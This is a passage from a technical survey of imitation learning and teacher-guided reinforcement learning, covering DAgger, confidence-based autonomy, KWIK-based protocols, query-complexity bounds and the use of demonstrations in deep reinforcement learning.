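The last step holds because k is at least 2. In the example, U_T is below 9 although V_T is 10. The gap must come from pessimistic mistakes on the teacher's route, because neither accurate predictions nor "I don't know" answers, which the planner replaces with the highest possible reward, can produce a gap of more than ε/k. By the Simulation Lemma, a real run of the teacher's policy encounters such a mistake with at least some minimum probability p, so the teacher gives at most P/p traces on average.

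When the teacher gives no trace, U_A is at or above the threshold. If the learner's policy is really worth at least U_A − ε/k, then

V_A ≥ V_T − ((k − 1)/k)·ε − ε/k = V_T − ε,

and the learner is close enough. Otherwise, the model overvalues the learner's policy by more than ε/k. The learner's own run then has at least a minimum probability of reaching a state-action pair where a predictor is ignorant or mistaken. The predictors give at most K "I don't know" answers and make at most M mistakes, so this can happen only polynomially often. A learner whose mistakes are all optimistic needs no traces at all.

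With k = 2, any learner worth less than 10 might receive a trace, because its announcement can be 1 too low. With k = 4, the threshold is 8.5 and the permitted error is 0.5, so only learners worth less than 9 might receive one. But halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison note that raising k can increase or decrease the number of traces, depending on the problem.

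The proof requires far more accuracy than anyone would use. For ε = 2, k = 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum value of 20, estimated transition probabilities must be within about 0.00003 of their true values. Estimating one slip probability that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.5 billion tries.

The theorem also requires K to be polynomial. A pure KWIK learner may answer "I don't know" about each of the lock's million settings. It then keeps announcing high values, so the teacher keeps waiting while the learner tries one setting after another. The protocol spares the teacher only if the designer has correctly identified in advance which parts of the environment the learner can explore efficiently.

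### Blocks world and the Wumpus

The first experiment used the noisy blocks world from 2010, and the teacher again chose the unreliable versions of the actions half the time. The learner had to find the actions' success rates and preconditions. Each precondition was a conjunction of three or four facts. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison compared three learners over 30 trials.

| Learner | Traces | Exploration |
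|---|---|---|
| KWIK | None, because its announced value stayed high | Exponentially long search for the preconditions |
| MBP | One for the preconditions, then more for several episodes | None on purpose |
| KWIK-MBP | One in 28 of the 30 trials | Learned the success rates alone |

The MBP learner used its extra traces to learn how often each action succeeded, which it could have learned alone. The KWIK-MBP learner learned these rates faster because it tried the actions it lacked data on, whereas the teacher's traces often repeated what the learner already knew. In the two exceptional trials, unlucky samples led to an inaccurate value estimate, and the teacher provided further traces at episodes 5 and 19.

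The second experiment tested whether the learner could surpass a teacher who ignored part of the task. It used a variant of Wumpus World, a standard toy problem named after its monster. The learner moved along a chain of five locations, shot arrows and picked berries, while the wumpus moved at random. A living wumpus added −5 to the reward, and picking a berry added +2. The teacher knew the best places to shoot the wumpus from but never picked berries.

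The chance of a hit depended on the exact locations of both the learner and the wumpus, so there were many combinations to test. The KWIK-MBP learner learned the rewards optimistically, using linear regression. For transitions with little data, it predicted that nothing would change, which was usually pessimistic.

The learner began with a high announced value and soon discovered the berries, but its model predicted that arrows would achieve nothing. Collecting berries beside a living wumpus gives a reward of −3 per step, and the announced value fell sharply. Once it dropped below the threshold, the teacher began to demonstrate hunting. The proportion of trials with traces rose at the second episode and declined until about the tenth. The learner then reached an optimal policy, killing the wumpus and picking berries.

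The MBP learner quickly learned to hunt but rarely discovered the berries, and KWIK-MBP's average reward overtook MBP's between episodes 5 and 10. The KWIK learner spent most of its time on unproductive exploration. The result shows that a learner can combine a teacher's skill with something the teacher never demonstrated.

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, however, chose this division of labour themselves. In theory, a KWIK learner can learn this kind of transition model efficiently when few factors influence each outcome. They assigned the transitions to the teacher because testing every combination would have taken too long in practice. Both experiments were small simulations with programmed teachers, and neither quantified the drawbacks of the exploration that replaced the demonstrations.

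### Judging a learner by watching it

A teacher does not need the announcement if it watches for long enough. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison propose that the learner run m episodes from the same start state before the teacher decides whether to demonstrate. During these episodes, the learner can explore what they call the zone of tractable exploration, the part of the environment where its present knowledge and predictors let it learn to act well with only a polynomial number of poor steps, judged only within that part. The name follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development".

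The waiting period has two parts, m = A₁ + A₂. A₁ is the PAC-MDP bound on the number of poor steps within the zone, because each episode may contain only one. A₂ is the number of runs needed to estimate the resulting policy's value within ε/k. The teacher then compares this estimate with the old threshold.

The estimate and the learner's own model may each be off by ε/k, so k must now be at least 4. With a teacher value of 10, ε = 2 and k = 4, the threshold is 8.5 and each error is at most 0.5. If the teacher measures less than 8.5, the true value of the learner's policy is less than 9, and its value in the learner's model is less than 9.5. The model therefore underestimates the value of the teacher's policy by more than 0.5, which is enough to make a trace useful.

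This preserves the bound on traces but makes the learner wait. If returns range from 0 to 20, then by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one policy's value to within 0.5 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs, in addition to the exploration. The teacher also has to know how long exploration should take, which depends on how the learner's predictors work.

Later methods use quicker signs to decide when a learner needs help. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) uses the change in a student's performance with assistance to estimate which skills the student is ready to learn. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023), the teacher takes control when its value estimates indicate that it should, or when several of these estimates disagree, which suggests that the learner is in an unfamiliar situation. The teacher then steps in to protect the learner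 in situations where the 2011 rule would let it explore.

### What a demonstration and a step cost

The TI bound minimises demonstrations and requires only that exploration be polynomial. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison justify this because they judge interactions with a teacher to be "far more costly" than a learner's own steps. This is usually true in simulation. *SUN* (2026) assumes $7.25 for an hour of human teleoperation and $0.51 for an hour on a graphics processor. Even at these prices, exploration saves money only if it replaces each hour of teleoperation with less than about 14 hours of computing, and a polynomial bound does not guarantee that.

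On physical robots, demonstrations can take even more human time. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation required two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour. Robots can take over some of this work. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), people demonstrated easy tasks, and the robots collected further data themselves for four harder ones. This took 4,241 seconds of operator time in total, including rescues after failed resets, compared with 9,909 seconds for demonstrating the hard tasks. The robots spent 6,776 seconds collecting data, or about 1.2 seconds for each second of human time saved. Part of the saving came from the demonstrations being easier, so the robots' own trials do not account for all of it.

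But a robot's own attempts also take time and sometimes need human help. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured both with a robot arm that moved a cube to a tray and back. In 51 minutes of robot time, failures took up 27% of the execution time when the robot kept trying, and 36% when it called for help after two failures in a row. That difference was not statistically significant, but the calls for help per success doubled. The robot also succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts to place the cube straight after a failed placement. The test had only five sessions, and the policies were not learning during it, but the result supports the 2011 argument that a few failures are a poor reason to interrupt a teacher.

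A fixed preference for exploration is therefore a simplification even where exploring can't do serious harm. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) makes the comparison explicit by having the teacher choose the demonstration that maximizes the learner's expected reward minus a penalty for giving the demonstration.

The premise fails where a step can do serious harm. Suppose a demonstration costs $100 and an ordinary step costs one cent, but each step in an unfamiliar area has a one in a thousand chance of destroying a $1 million robot. The expected cost of such a step is about $1,000, ten times that of the demonstration. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives an extreme version in which the learner can either act or safely do nothing. Rewards for acting have an upper limit but no lower limit, and similar situations bring similar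 rewards. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, there is a reward function for which any learner that always acts on the first round has an infinite expected loss.

The 2011 rule is particularly unsuitable here. If a robot at the top of a stairwell has never driven forward, its predictor outputs "I don't know" and the planner assumes the maximum reward. The robot therefore reports a high value, the teacher gives no demonstration, and the robot drives over the edge. The robot could instead respond to "I don't know" by asking the teacher before it moves.

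## 2009 to 2025: the learner decides when to ask

A robot that can ask a teacher before it moves needs a rule for when to ask. If it asks too rarely, it may still drive over the edge, and if it asks too often, it saves the teacher little work compared with steering it directly. The 2011 protocol left this decision to the teacher, and its teacher interaction bound counts whole demonstrations. In other work, the learner decides when to ask about a state it has reached, and the teacher replies with a single action or preference. The learner usually sees no reward, so it tries to match the teacher rather than find the best possible policy.

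### A car that asks when it is unsure

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) fitted a classifier to the teacher's actions and let the learner act alone only in states that passed two tests.

In the first test, the learner asks if the present state is too far from the nearest demonstrated state. The limit is three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour. If that average is 2, the learner asks in any state at least 6 away from every demonstrated state.

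The second test requires the classifier's confidence to exceed a threshold. To set it, the algorithm holds back some demonstrations, finds those the classifier gets wrong, and averages the classifier's confidence in these wrong answers. For example, errors made with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give a threshold of 0.6. Each decision boundary has its own threshold.

The distance test detects unfamiliar states, while the confidence test detects ambiguous ones, where the teacher chose different actions in similar situations. The confidence test alone would miss some unfamiliar states. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

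When a state fails either test, the learner stops and waits for the teacher to choose an action, so the method needs an environment where stopping is safe. The teacher can also correct a mistake afterwards by giving the action the learner should have taken.

Chernova and Veloso tried the method in a driving simulator. The learner's car travelled at 60 mph among cars moving at 20 to 40 mph, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. All versions started with the same 300 demonstrated actions, which the totals below include.

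| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrated actions | Time in collision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, several adjusted thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner with adjusted thresholds, plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

The learner's questions were more useful than the demonstrations the teacher picked in advance. But the method has no guarantee. In the third row, the car had stopped asking but still hit other cars, typically because it merged too close to them. It was confident in these mistakes, and only corrections removed them. Corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the combined method, but the car had 278 collisions during training instead of 188. The only teacher was one of the two researchers, so the experiment does not show how well the method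 works for other people.

An inconsistent teacher causes a different problem. A driver may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, because both are fine. The classifier's confidence then stays low near obstacles, so the learner keeps asking there no matter how many answers it gets.

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a more principled way to set a threshold, using states sampled from the learner's own runs so that a rate chosen in advance controls the expected number of questions. Setting this rate does not by itself limit how often the learner is confidently wrong.

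### DAgger and the square of the horizon

Small errors can do a lot of harm when they lead the learner into states the teacher never visited. Suppose a robot should keep to the left of two lanes for 100 steps. The teacher's recordings show only the left lane, and the robot learns to stay in whichever lane it is in. On 1% of steps it changes lane by mistake. It then stays in the right lane until another mistake brings it back, so it spends an average of 28.7 steps in the wrong lane. Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 raises this average from 0.52 to 1.86, a factor of 3.6.

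The formula behind these figures appears in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, who took it from a similar example. Suppose a learner disagrees with the teacher with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over H steps, the learner makes about Hε first mistakes, and each may spoil up to H further steps, so the total extra loss can reach H²ε.

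Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data as follows.

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The learner runs its policy. The teacher labels every state it visits with the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data, fits a new policy, and returns to step 2.
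4. After the last round, the learner keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

If asked what to do in the right lane, the teacher would say "move left". If the learner then makes the wrong move on 1% of steps in either lane, it spends only one step in 100 in the wrong lane on average.

In the proof, the learner takes over from the teacher one step at a time. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes control immediately afterwards. If the learner controls the first t + 1 steps instead of the first t, the expected cost rises by at most u times the probability that learner and teacher disagree at the extra step. Over all H steps, the total extra cost is at most uHε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner reaches. With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 5, this bound is 5, whereas H²ε is 100, the maximum cost of any run. But if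 a wrong action sends the robot down a stairwell, u can be as large as H, and the bound is then no better than H²ε.

Each new policy leads the learner to new states, so the proof must also show that training can achieve a low error in those states. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a problem in online learning, where the data change from round to round. Under their assumptions, after roughly H rounds, the average error of the successive policies is close to that of the best single policy on all the data. At least one of the successive policies must do as well as this average.

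One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space. A learner trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained on recordings often got stuck against obstacles, because its teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. The learner trained with DAgger also got stuck, but it learned to get out from the teacher's labels for those positions.

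DAgger uses many labels, since each lap of the racing game added about 1,000. It also collects them after the learner has acted, so the kart had to fall off the track before the teacher could help, and the game then put it back.

### Comparing two actions at a time

A KWIK learner could decide which of these labels it needs, because it must be accurate whenever it does not say "I don't know". In 2015, Nagarajan and Ravindran, in *KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this property to choose the questions. Their learner does not know the rewards, but it assumes that the value of every action is a weighted sum of known features:

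Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a).

The features φ describe what the action leads to in the long run, and the unknown weights w give the rewards. Suppose the robot in the middle of the corridor can expect to spend four steps in cell 1 if it goes left, and five steps in cell 5 if it goes right. The features count the expected steps in cells 1 and 5, so they are (4, 0) for left and (0, 5) for right. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 4.5.

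To choose between them, the learner needs only the sign of

w·[φ(s, right) − φ(s, left)] = 0.1·(−4) + 0.9·5 = 4.1.

The sign depends on which side of a plane the difference in features lies, where the plane passes through the origin and is determined by w. The learner can therefore learn about the rewards by solving a classification problem in which the teacher says which of two actions is better. It is a large assumption that the learner knows the features, because working out how long the robot will spend in each cell normally requires the transition probabilities, which the learners in the earlier protocols had to discover.

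The ordinary KWIK definition does not suit this problem, because a label of "better" or "worse" cannot be nearly right. A learner that had to label every pair correctly would have to locate the plane exactly, and might never stop asking about pairs close to it. Nagarajan and Ravindran therefore changed the definition. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer the classifier gives for a difference x with |w·x| > ε must have the correct sign. It may make any number of mistakes when |w·x| ≤ ε. The number of "I don't know" answers must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features.

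Sayedi and colleagues studied a different trade-off, in which a learner may make a limited number of mistakes anywhere. Mistakes inside the band do little harm to a learner choosing between two actions, because the actions are worth almost the same.

In each state, the learner starts with the first action as its candidate and uses the classifier to compare the candidate with each of the other actions in turn. If the classifier outputs "I don't know", the teacher says which of the two is better. The winner becomes the candidate, and the learner performs the final candidate.

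With A actions, the classifier's tolerance is τ = ε/(A − 1). Nagarajan and Ravindran prove by induction that if the learner has asked nothing in a state, its candidate after i actions is within (i − 1)τ of the best of those i actions. This is true for i = 1, when there is only one action. Now suppose it is true for i actions, and the classifier compares the candidate with the next action.

- If the learner switches, the new candidate is worse than the old one by at most τ. It is therefore within iτ of the best action so far.
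- If the learner keeps the old candidate, the new action is better by at most τ. The old candidate was already within (i − 1)τ of the best earlier action, so it is within iτ of the best of all i + 1.

After all A actions, the gap is at most (A − 1)τ = ε. With five actions and ε = 0.2, τ is 0.05. An action worth 1.00 could be replaced in turn by actions worth 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, but the total loss would be 0.16, which is still below 0.2.

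The result covers a single decision in a state where the learner did not ask the teacher. When the learner does ask, it follows the teacher's answer, which may be wrong. Small losses can also add up over an episode. For example, a loss of 0.2 at each of 100 steps totals 20.

How many questions the learner needs depends on the classifier. Nagarajan and Ravindran give one for the simplest case, where each input is a point on a line of length 1 and the labels change at one unknown place. It divides the line into 2/ε segments and asks about points in a segment until it has on the order of (1/ε²)·ln(2/(εδ)) answers. After that, it predicts the majority answer for the segment. The total is on the order of

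(1/ε³)·ln(2/(εδ)).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there are 20 segments with about 599 answers each, or about 12,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires the teacher to be right more than 60% of the time, except very close to the boundary. Nearly all the questions serve to average out the teacher's errors. If the teacher were always right, 20 questions would be enough, one per segment.

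The method does not scale to many features. Dividing each of ten dimensions into 20 segments would give about ten trillion cells. Nagarajan and Ravindran left the design of an efficient classifier for the general case to future work. They therefore proved that the actions the learner takes without asking are nearly optimal if such a classifier exists, but not that the learner needs only a reasonable number of questions.

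### A teacher who is sometimes wrong

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proved a bound on the number of questions the learner asks, for a broad range of models. It assumes that the teacher's answers are noisy. The learner tries to match the policy that always takes the teacher's most likely answer. This policy can be much better than the teacher's actual behaviour.

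When there are two actions, a model gives each state a score between −1 and 1. A score of 0.4 means the teacher says "right" with probability (1 + 0.4)/2, or 70%, and "left" otherwise. The size of the score, here 0.4, is called the margin and equals the difference between the probabilities of the two answers.

The learner fits a model to the teacher's answers and also considers every other model that fits them almost as well. Let Δ be the largest difference between the fitted model's score and any of these other models' scores in the current state. The learner asks the teacher when the absolute value of the fitted score is at most Δ. With a score of 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, the plausible scores run from 0.3 to 0.5, so they all indicate "right" and the learner does not ask. With the same score and Δ = 0.5, they run from −0.1 to 0.9, so they don't all indicate "right" and the learner asks.

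With high probability, the true model is among the plausible ones, and in that case every action the learner takes without asking is the teacher's most likely choice. Chernova and Veloso's distance threshold had no such justification. In the published algorithm, however, the learner acts before it asks, so the answer improves its later decisions but cannot prevent a mistake in the current one.

Suppose there are T episodes of H steps, and F candidate models for each step. Let T_h(ε) be the number of episodes in which the policy to be matched would reach a state with a margin of at most ε at step h. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the total regret is at most

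H·Σ_h [T_h(ε) + (ln F)/ε²],

and the number of questions is at most

H·Σ_h [T_h(ε) + E·(ln F)/ε²].

Both bounds hold for every ε, so the learner does not need to know the margin.

The regret bound follows from looking at the learner's first wrong action in an episode. Until then, the learner has followed the same path as the policy it is trying to match. If the margin in that state is at most ε, T_h(ε) already counts the episode. If the margin is larger, the learner must have asked, because its actions are correct whenever it doesn't ask. Its fitted score had the wrong sign, so the score was off by more than ε. The sum of squared errors over all asked states is on the order of ln F, so such errors can happen only about (ln F)/ε² times for each step h. Each episode with a wrong action loses at most H.

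This argument requires the teacher to be confident only in the states that good behavior leads to. A driver may not know what to do in a skid, but this does not affect T_h(ε) if good driving never leads to one.

The factor E is the eluder dimension of the class of models. It is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, at each state, some model in the class clearly disagrees with the truth despite nearly agreeing with it at all earlier states. E is roughly d for linear models with d features and about 1,000 for a table of 1,000 unrelated states, where an answer in one state gives no information about the others.

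For example, if H = 10, E = 10, each step has a million candidate models, and the margin is above 0.5 everywhere on the right path, the bound is about 55,000 questions, regardless of the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, that is about one question per 180 steps. Sekhari and colleagues also proved, for single decisions, that some dependence on a quantity like E is unavoidable. In one class of 1,000 models, a learner that asks fewer than 1,000 questions in a million rounds can have a regret of at least 1,000.

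For linear models, this comes close to the classifier that Nagarajan and Ravindran needed. But it assumes more about the teacher, because the probability of a correct answer must follow the model's scores. They wanted to assume only that the teacher is right somewhat more often than wrong, except near the boundary.

When the teacher is noisy, asking questions can be exponentially more efficient than learning from recordings. Sekhari and colleagues give a problem in which learning from recordings alone takes on the order of 2^H runs. A simple case suggests why. A teacher who makes the right move with probability 5/8 completes 20 moves without error about once in 12,000 runs, so the recordings rarely show the end of the task. A learner that asks can combine many answers about the first move to work out the right one, then go on to the second.

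Computing Δ exactly is impractical for models much more complex than a linear one, so Sekhari and colleagues approximated it in their experiments, which used a small neural network. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Their learner improved more slowly than DAgger but asked far fewer questions. In another test, the learner did better than the best of several teachers, each of which knew what to do in only one range of cart positions and acted at random elsewhere.

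### What questions add to recordings

When the teacher is reliable, the case for asking the teacher is weaker than the analysis of DAgger suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that plain copying can also avoid error that grows with the square of the horizon if the learner uses one policy for all time steps and fits it with the logarithmic loss, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities.

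If a teacher always takes the same action in the same state, the loss from imitating the teacher usually grows at most in proportion to the horizon. Suppose the teacher's policy is one of B deterministic policies. A policy that departs from the teacher's actions somewhere in a run with probability p agrees with all n recorded runs with probability at most e^(−pn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits the recordings departs from the teacher in at most a fraction ln(B/δ)/n of runs. For a million policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, this fraction is 1.7%, however long the runs are. If no run can earn more than R, the loss is at most 1.7% of R, and R usually grows in proportion to the horizon.

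The bound is again quadratic in the horizon H if the learner may use an unrelated policy at every time step, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' bound of S·H²/N, because the steps of a run then no longer help to identify a single policy. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no learner that asks questions can improve on the new bound in general. However, they measured data in whole runs and assumed that the teacher labels every state in each run.

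Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted single labels instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state from the run at random, asks for the teacher's action there, and updates the policy immediately. After N labels, its loss is on the order of u·H·(ln B)/N, where u is again the loss from one wrong action. Copying from recordings with N labelled steps gives a loss on the order of R·H·(ln B)/N. If R is 100 and u is 5, asking has the better bound as long as an answer costs well under 20 times as much as a recorded step.

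STAGGER matched or exceeded copying with half as many labels on several of four simulated walking and running tasks. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

Li and Zhang also combined recordings with questions, and constructed a problem in which neither is enough alone. The teacher walks along the edge of a cliff and sometimes drifts onto a safe slope. A wrong step at the edge is fatal, while a wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area. The teacher never enters the rest area, so the recordings do not show how to leave it. A learner that relies only on questions falls off the cliff too often to see much of the edge. A learner with both can learn to walk along the edge from the recordings, and learn the way out of the rest area by asking a few questions there. For S states and H steps, this takes on the order of S/H recordings, ignoring logarithms, and a constant number of questions.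 S recordings alone, or H·S questions alone, can still leave a loss proportional to H.

These results require that the learner can represent the teacher's policy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if the policy is outside the class the learner can choose from, access to the teacher need not improve the guarantee, even if the teacher reveals action values. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building policies from value functions instead of choosing from a fixed class.

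The driver who passes obstacles on either side illustrates the advantage. Twenty obstacles allow about a million ways of choosing sides, and a learner that copies actions has to find out which one the driver uses. A single value function covers them all because it gives both sides of each obstacle the same value.

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, learns a policy one time step at a time. At each step, it runs the policy learned so far and queries the teacher for an action in the states it reaches. It then finds the candidate value function that most favours the teacher's actions over its own, and shifts its policy towards actions with high values under that function. It repeats this many times and averages the resulting policies. If the teacher's true value function is among the candidates, the averaged policy does nearly as well as the teacher.

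An improved version needs on the order of H³·Q²·ln(M/δ)/ε² answers, up to logarithms, where M is the number of candidate functions, Q is the maximum total reward and ε is the permitted loss. This bound does not depend on the number of states. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner that cannot ask questions needs on the order of S/ε recordings for some problems with S states, even with two-step episodes and only two candidate functions.

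OVI was also tested on four standard control tasks, with a teacher whose neural network had 64 units in each layer. DAgger and plain copying did well when the learner's network was the same size as the teacher's, but did worse with smaller networks. OVI still performed well with two units per layer.

### Traces, labels and preferences

| Work | What the teacher provides | What the bound counts |
|---|---|---|
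| Walsh and colleagues, 2010 and 2011 | A trace with rewards | Traces |
| Chernova and Veloso | One action when the learner asks, plus corrections | No bound |
| Ross and colleagues | An action for every state visited | Rounds of runs and labels |
| Nagarajan and Ravindran | A preference between two actions | Preferences, for one-dimensional inputs |
| Sekhari and colleagues | One noisy action when the learner asks | Labels |
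| Li and Zhang | An action for one state per run | Labels |
| Viano and colleagues | Actions in states the learner reaches | Labels |

Counts of traces, labels and preferences can't be compared directly. Twenty traces of 100 steps contain 2,000 labelled states, and finding the best of five actions can take four pairwise preferences. A trace also shows the rewards and what each action leads to, so a learner can plan with it and surpass the teacher, while a label shows only what the teacher would do. Giving a preference takes judgement but no skill at the controls, so even someone who could not drive the car might provide one.

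An isolated label usually takes more effort than one step of a demonstration, because the teacher has to work out what is happening before answering. Li and Zhang's cost ratio allows for this. None of the bounds includes the time the teacher spends on call between questions.

The bounds on performance over whole episodes also depend on resets. DAgger's kart is put back on the track, and Li and Zhang's learner can fall off the cliff in one episode and start the next at the top. Nagarajan and Ravindran's guarantee for actions the learner takes without asking applies to each state separately and needs no reset. However, it depends on the missing classifier and on features that already describe the long-run results of every action.

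## 2017 to 2026: demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning and language models

R-max treats an action as unknown until the learner has tried it a fixed number of times in the same state. A program that learns a video game from the screen cannot use this rule, because it rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, so nearly every state would stay unknown. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the picture. The network returns an estimate for any picture, even an unfamiliar one, but doesn't show how much data the estimate is based on. Optimistic planning needs that information, and Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to extract from a neural network. Many deep reinforcement learning programs therefore explore by occasionally pressing a random button.

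This rarely works when the reward is far away, as at the end of a long corridor. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two buttons. The correct button leads to the next choice, the wrong one ends the episode, and the only reward comes after the twentieth correct choice. A learner that presses at random succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 episodes, or about 2.1 million presses. Unlike the combination lock, this task is easy for a learner that counts how often it has tried each button at each choice. One failure at each choice shows which button is correct there, so this learner needs at most 21 episodes to reach the reward, whereas a learner that only reinforces rewarded actions learns nothing from the failures.

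Montezuma's Revenge has the same structure. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). Some researchers have replaced visit counts with models that estimate how familiar a picture is. Two such systems scored about 3,700 and 6,600 points, while expert human players can score over 700,000.

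### Keeping the demonstrations in the training data

Deep Q-learning trains its network on a memory of past steps and overwrites the oldest ones when the memory is full. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) put recordings of human play into this memory and never overwrote them. A person played each of 42 Atari games 3 to 12 times, giving 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game. The learner first trained on the recordings alone, then on a mixture of the recordings and its own play.

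Recordings cause a problem for this kind of training. The network learns an action's value from the reward plus the highest value it estimates for any action in the next state. In each recorded state the person took only one of 18 possible actions, so the estimates for the other 17 are arbitrary. The highest of them is probably much too high, and training spreads the error to earlier states. Hester and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

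max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_T),

where a_T is the teacher's action and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the network values the teacher's action at 5.0 and another at 6.3, the penalty is 6.3 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 2.1. It disappears once every other action is at least 0.8 below the teacher's. Unlike an optimistic bonus, this penalty makes untried actions look worse than what the teacher did. It applies only to the recorded steps, so elsewhere the learner can come to prefer other actions.

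Over the first million steps, the learner with demonstrations did better than a similar learner without them in 41 of the 42 games. The learner without them needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The long-run scores were more mixed.

| Game | Human | Learner with demonstrations | Learner without | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300–34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
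| Private Eye | 70,375–74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 3,662–47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Hero | 35,155–99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Road Runner | 8,400–20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |

The learner with demonstrations beat its best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games. But the learner without them had the higher long-run score in 22, so in about half of the games the demonstrations saved time without leading to better play in the end. They made a lasting difference in games where rewards are rare. Even among those games, the learner with demonstrations scored far below the human demonstrator in Montezuma's Revenge and did no better than plain imitation in Private Eye and Pitfall.

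Hester and colleagues' method stored recordings of human play in memory and also trained the network to imitate the person. In Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, it did much better than two methods that only stored the recordings. One of these began with the recordings in memory but did not keep them there, while the other kept them throughout training.

### Starting near the end

Salimans and Chen used a recording only as a source of starting points. In the chain of 20 choices, the learner starts just before the last one, with the first 19 already made. A random press is correct half the time, so the learner needs two tries on average. It then starts one choice earlier, finds that button in another two tries on average, and has already learned how to finish. If one success is enough to learn a choice, the whole chain takes an average of 40 short episodes and 230 presses, compared with 2.1 million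 presses if the learner always starts at the beginning. Episodes increase in proportion to the number of choices, but presses increase with the square of that number because successful runs get longer. In a simulated chain of this kind, Salimans and Chen confirmed that the growth is quadratic with a demonstration and exponential without one.

The demonstration for Montezuma's Revenge was a single game of 71,500 points, recorded with a tool that let the demonstrators rewind and correct mistakes. The learner started near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its runs matched or beat the recorded score for the rest of the game, the starting point moved back a little. After about 50 billion frames of training, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, the learner played from the beginning and scored 74,500. It collected diamonds that the demonstrators had missed and used a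 key that they had not known would reappear after a while.

The policy was fragile, however. Its average score fell to about 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time. The method also failed to train all the way back to the start of the demonstration on Gravitar and Pitfall, and training took too much computation to repeat the Montezuma experiment and see how reliable it was. The main limitation is that the method needs a way to restore any state in the recording. A game emulator can do this by loading a saved state, but it is harder to return a robot arm to the middle of a grasp.

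### Letting a guide act first

Uchendu and colleagues replaced the saved states with a guide policy, which can come from demonstrations, earlier training or a hand-written program. The guide controls the first h steps of each episode and the learner controls the rest. Whenever the two together perform well enough, h shrinks, until the learner acts alone. Every episode begins from an ordinary start state.

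Starting the learner from a trained policy is simpler but can fail. In one test, Uchendu and colleagues gave a learner a trained policy but an untrained network for estimating values. Training on the network's bad estimates made the learner lose its initial skill.

Their theorem requires the guide to visit the states that the best policy visits. It need not take the right actions there, which is a weaker condition than the coverage that guarantees for fixed recordings usually demand. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the guide visit a state at a given step. After T samples, a simplified version of the method with random exploration falls short of the best policy by at most the order of

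C·H^(5/2)·√S·A/√T

in a finite environment. The samples needed therefore grow with C² but only polynomially with the horizon H, whereas random exploration without a guide can need exponentially many. In the chain of 20 choices, a guide that presses the correct button 90% of the time reaches the last choice in 13.5% of its runs, so C is 7.4. A guide that presses at random has a C of 524,288, and the exponential cost is back.

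Another test of the method used a simulated robot arm that received camera images and was rewarded only for a successful grasp. The figures are success rates, and each learner had the same demonstrations.

| Method | Any object, 20 demonstrations | Chosen object, 20 demonstrations | Any object, 20,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19% | 5% | 92% |
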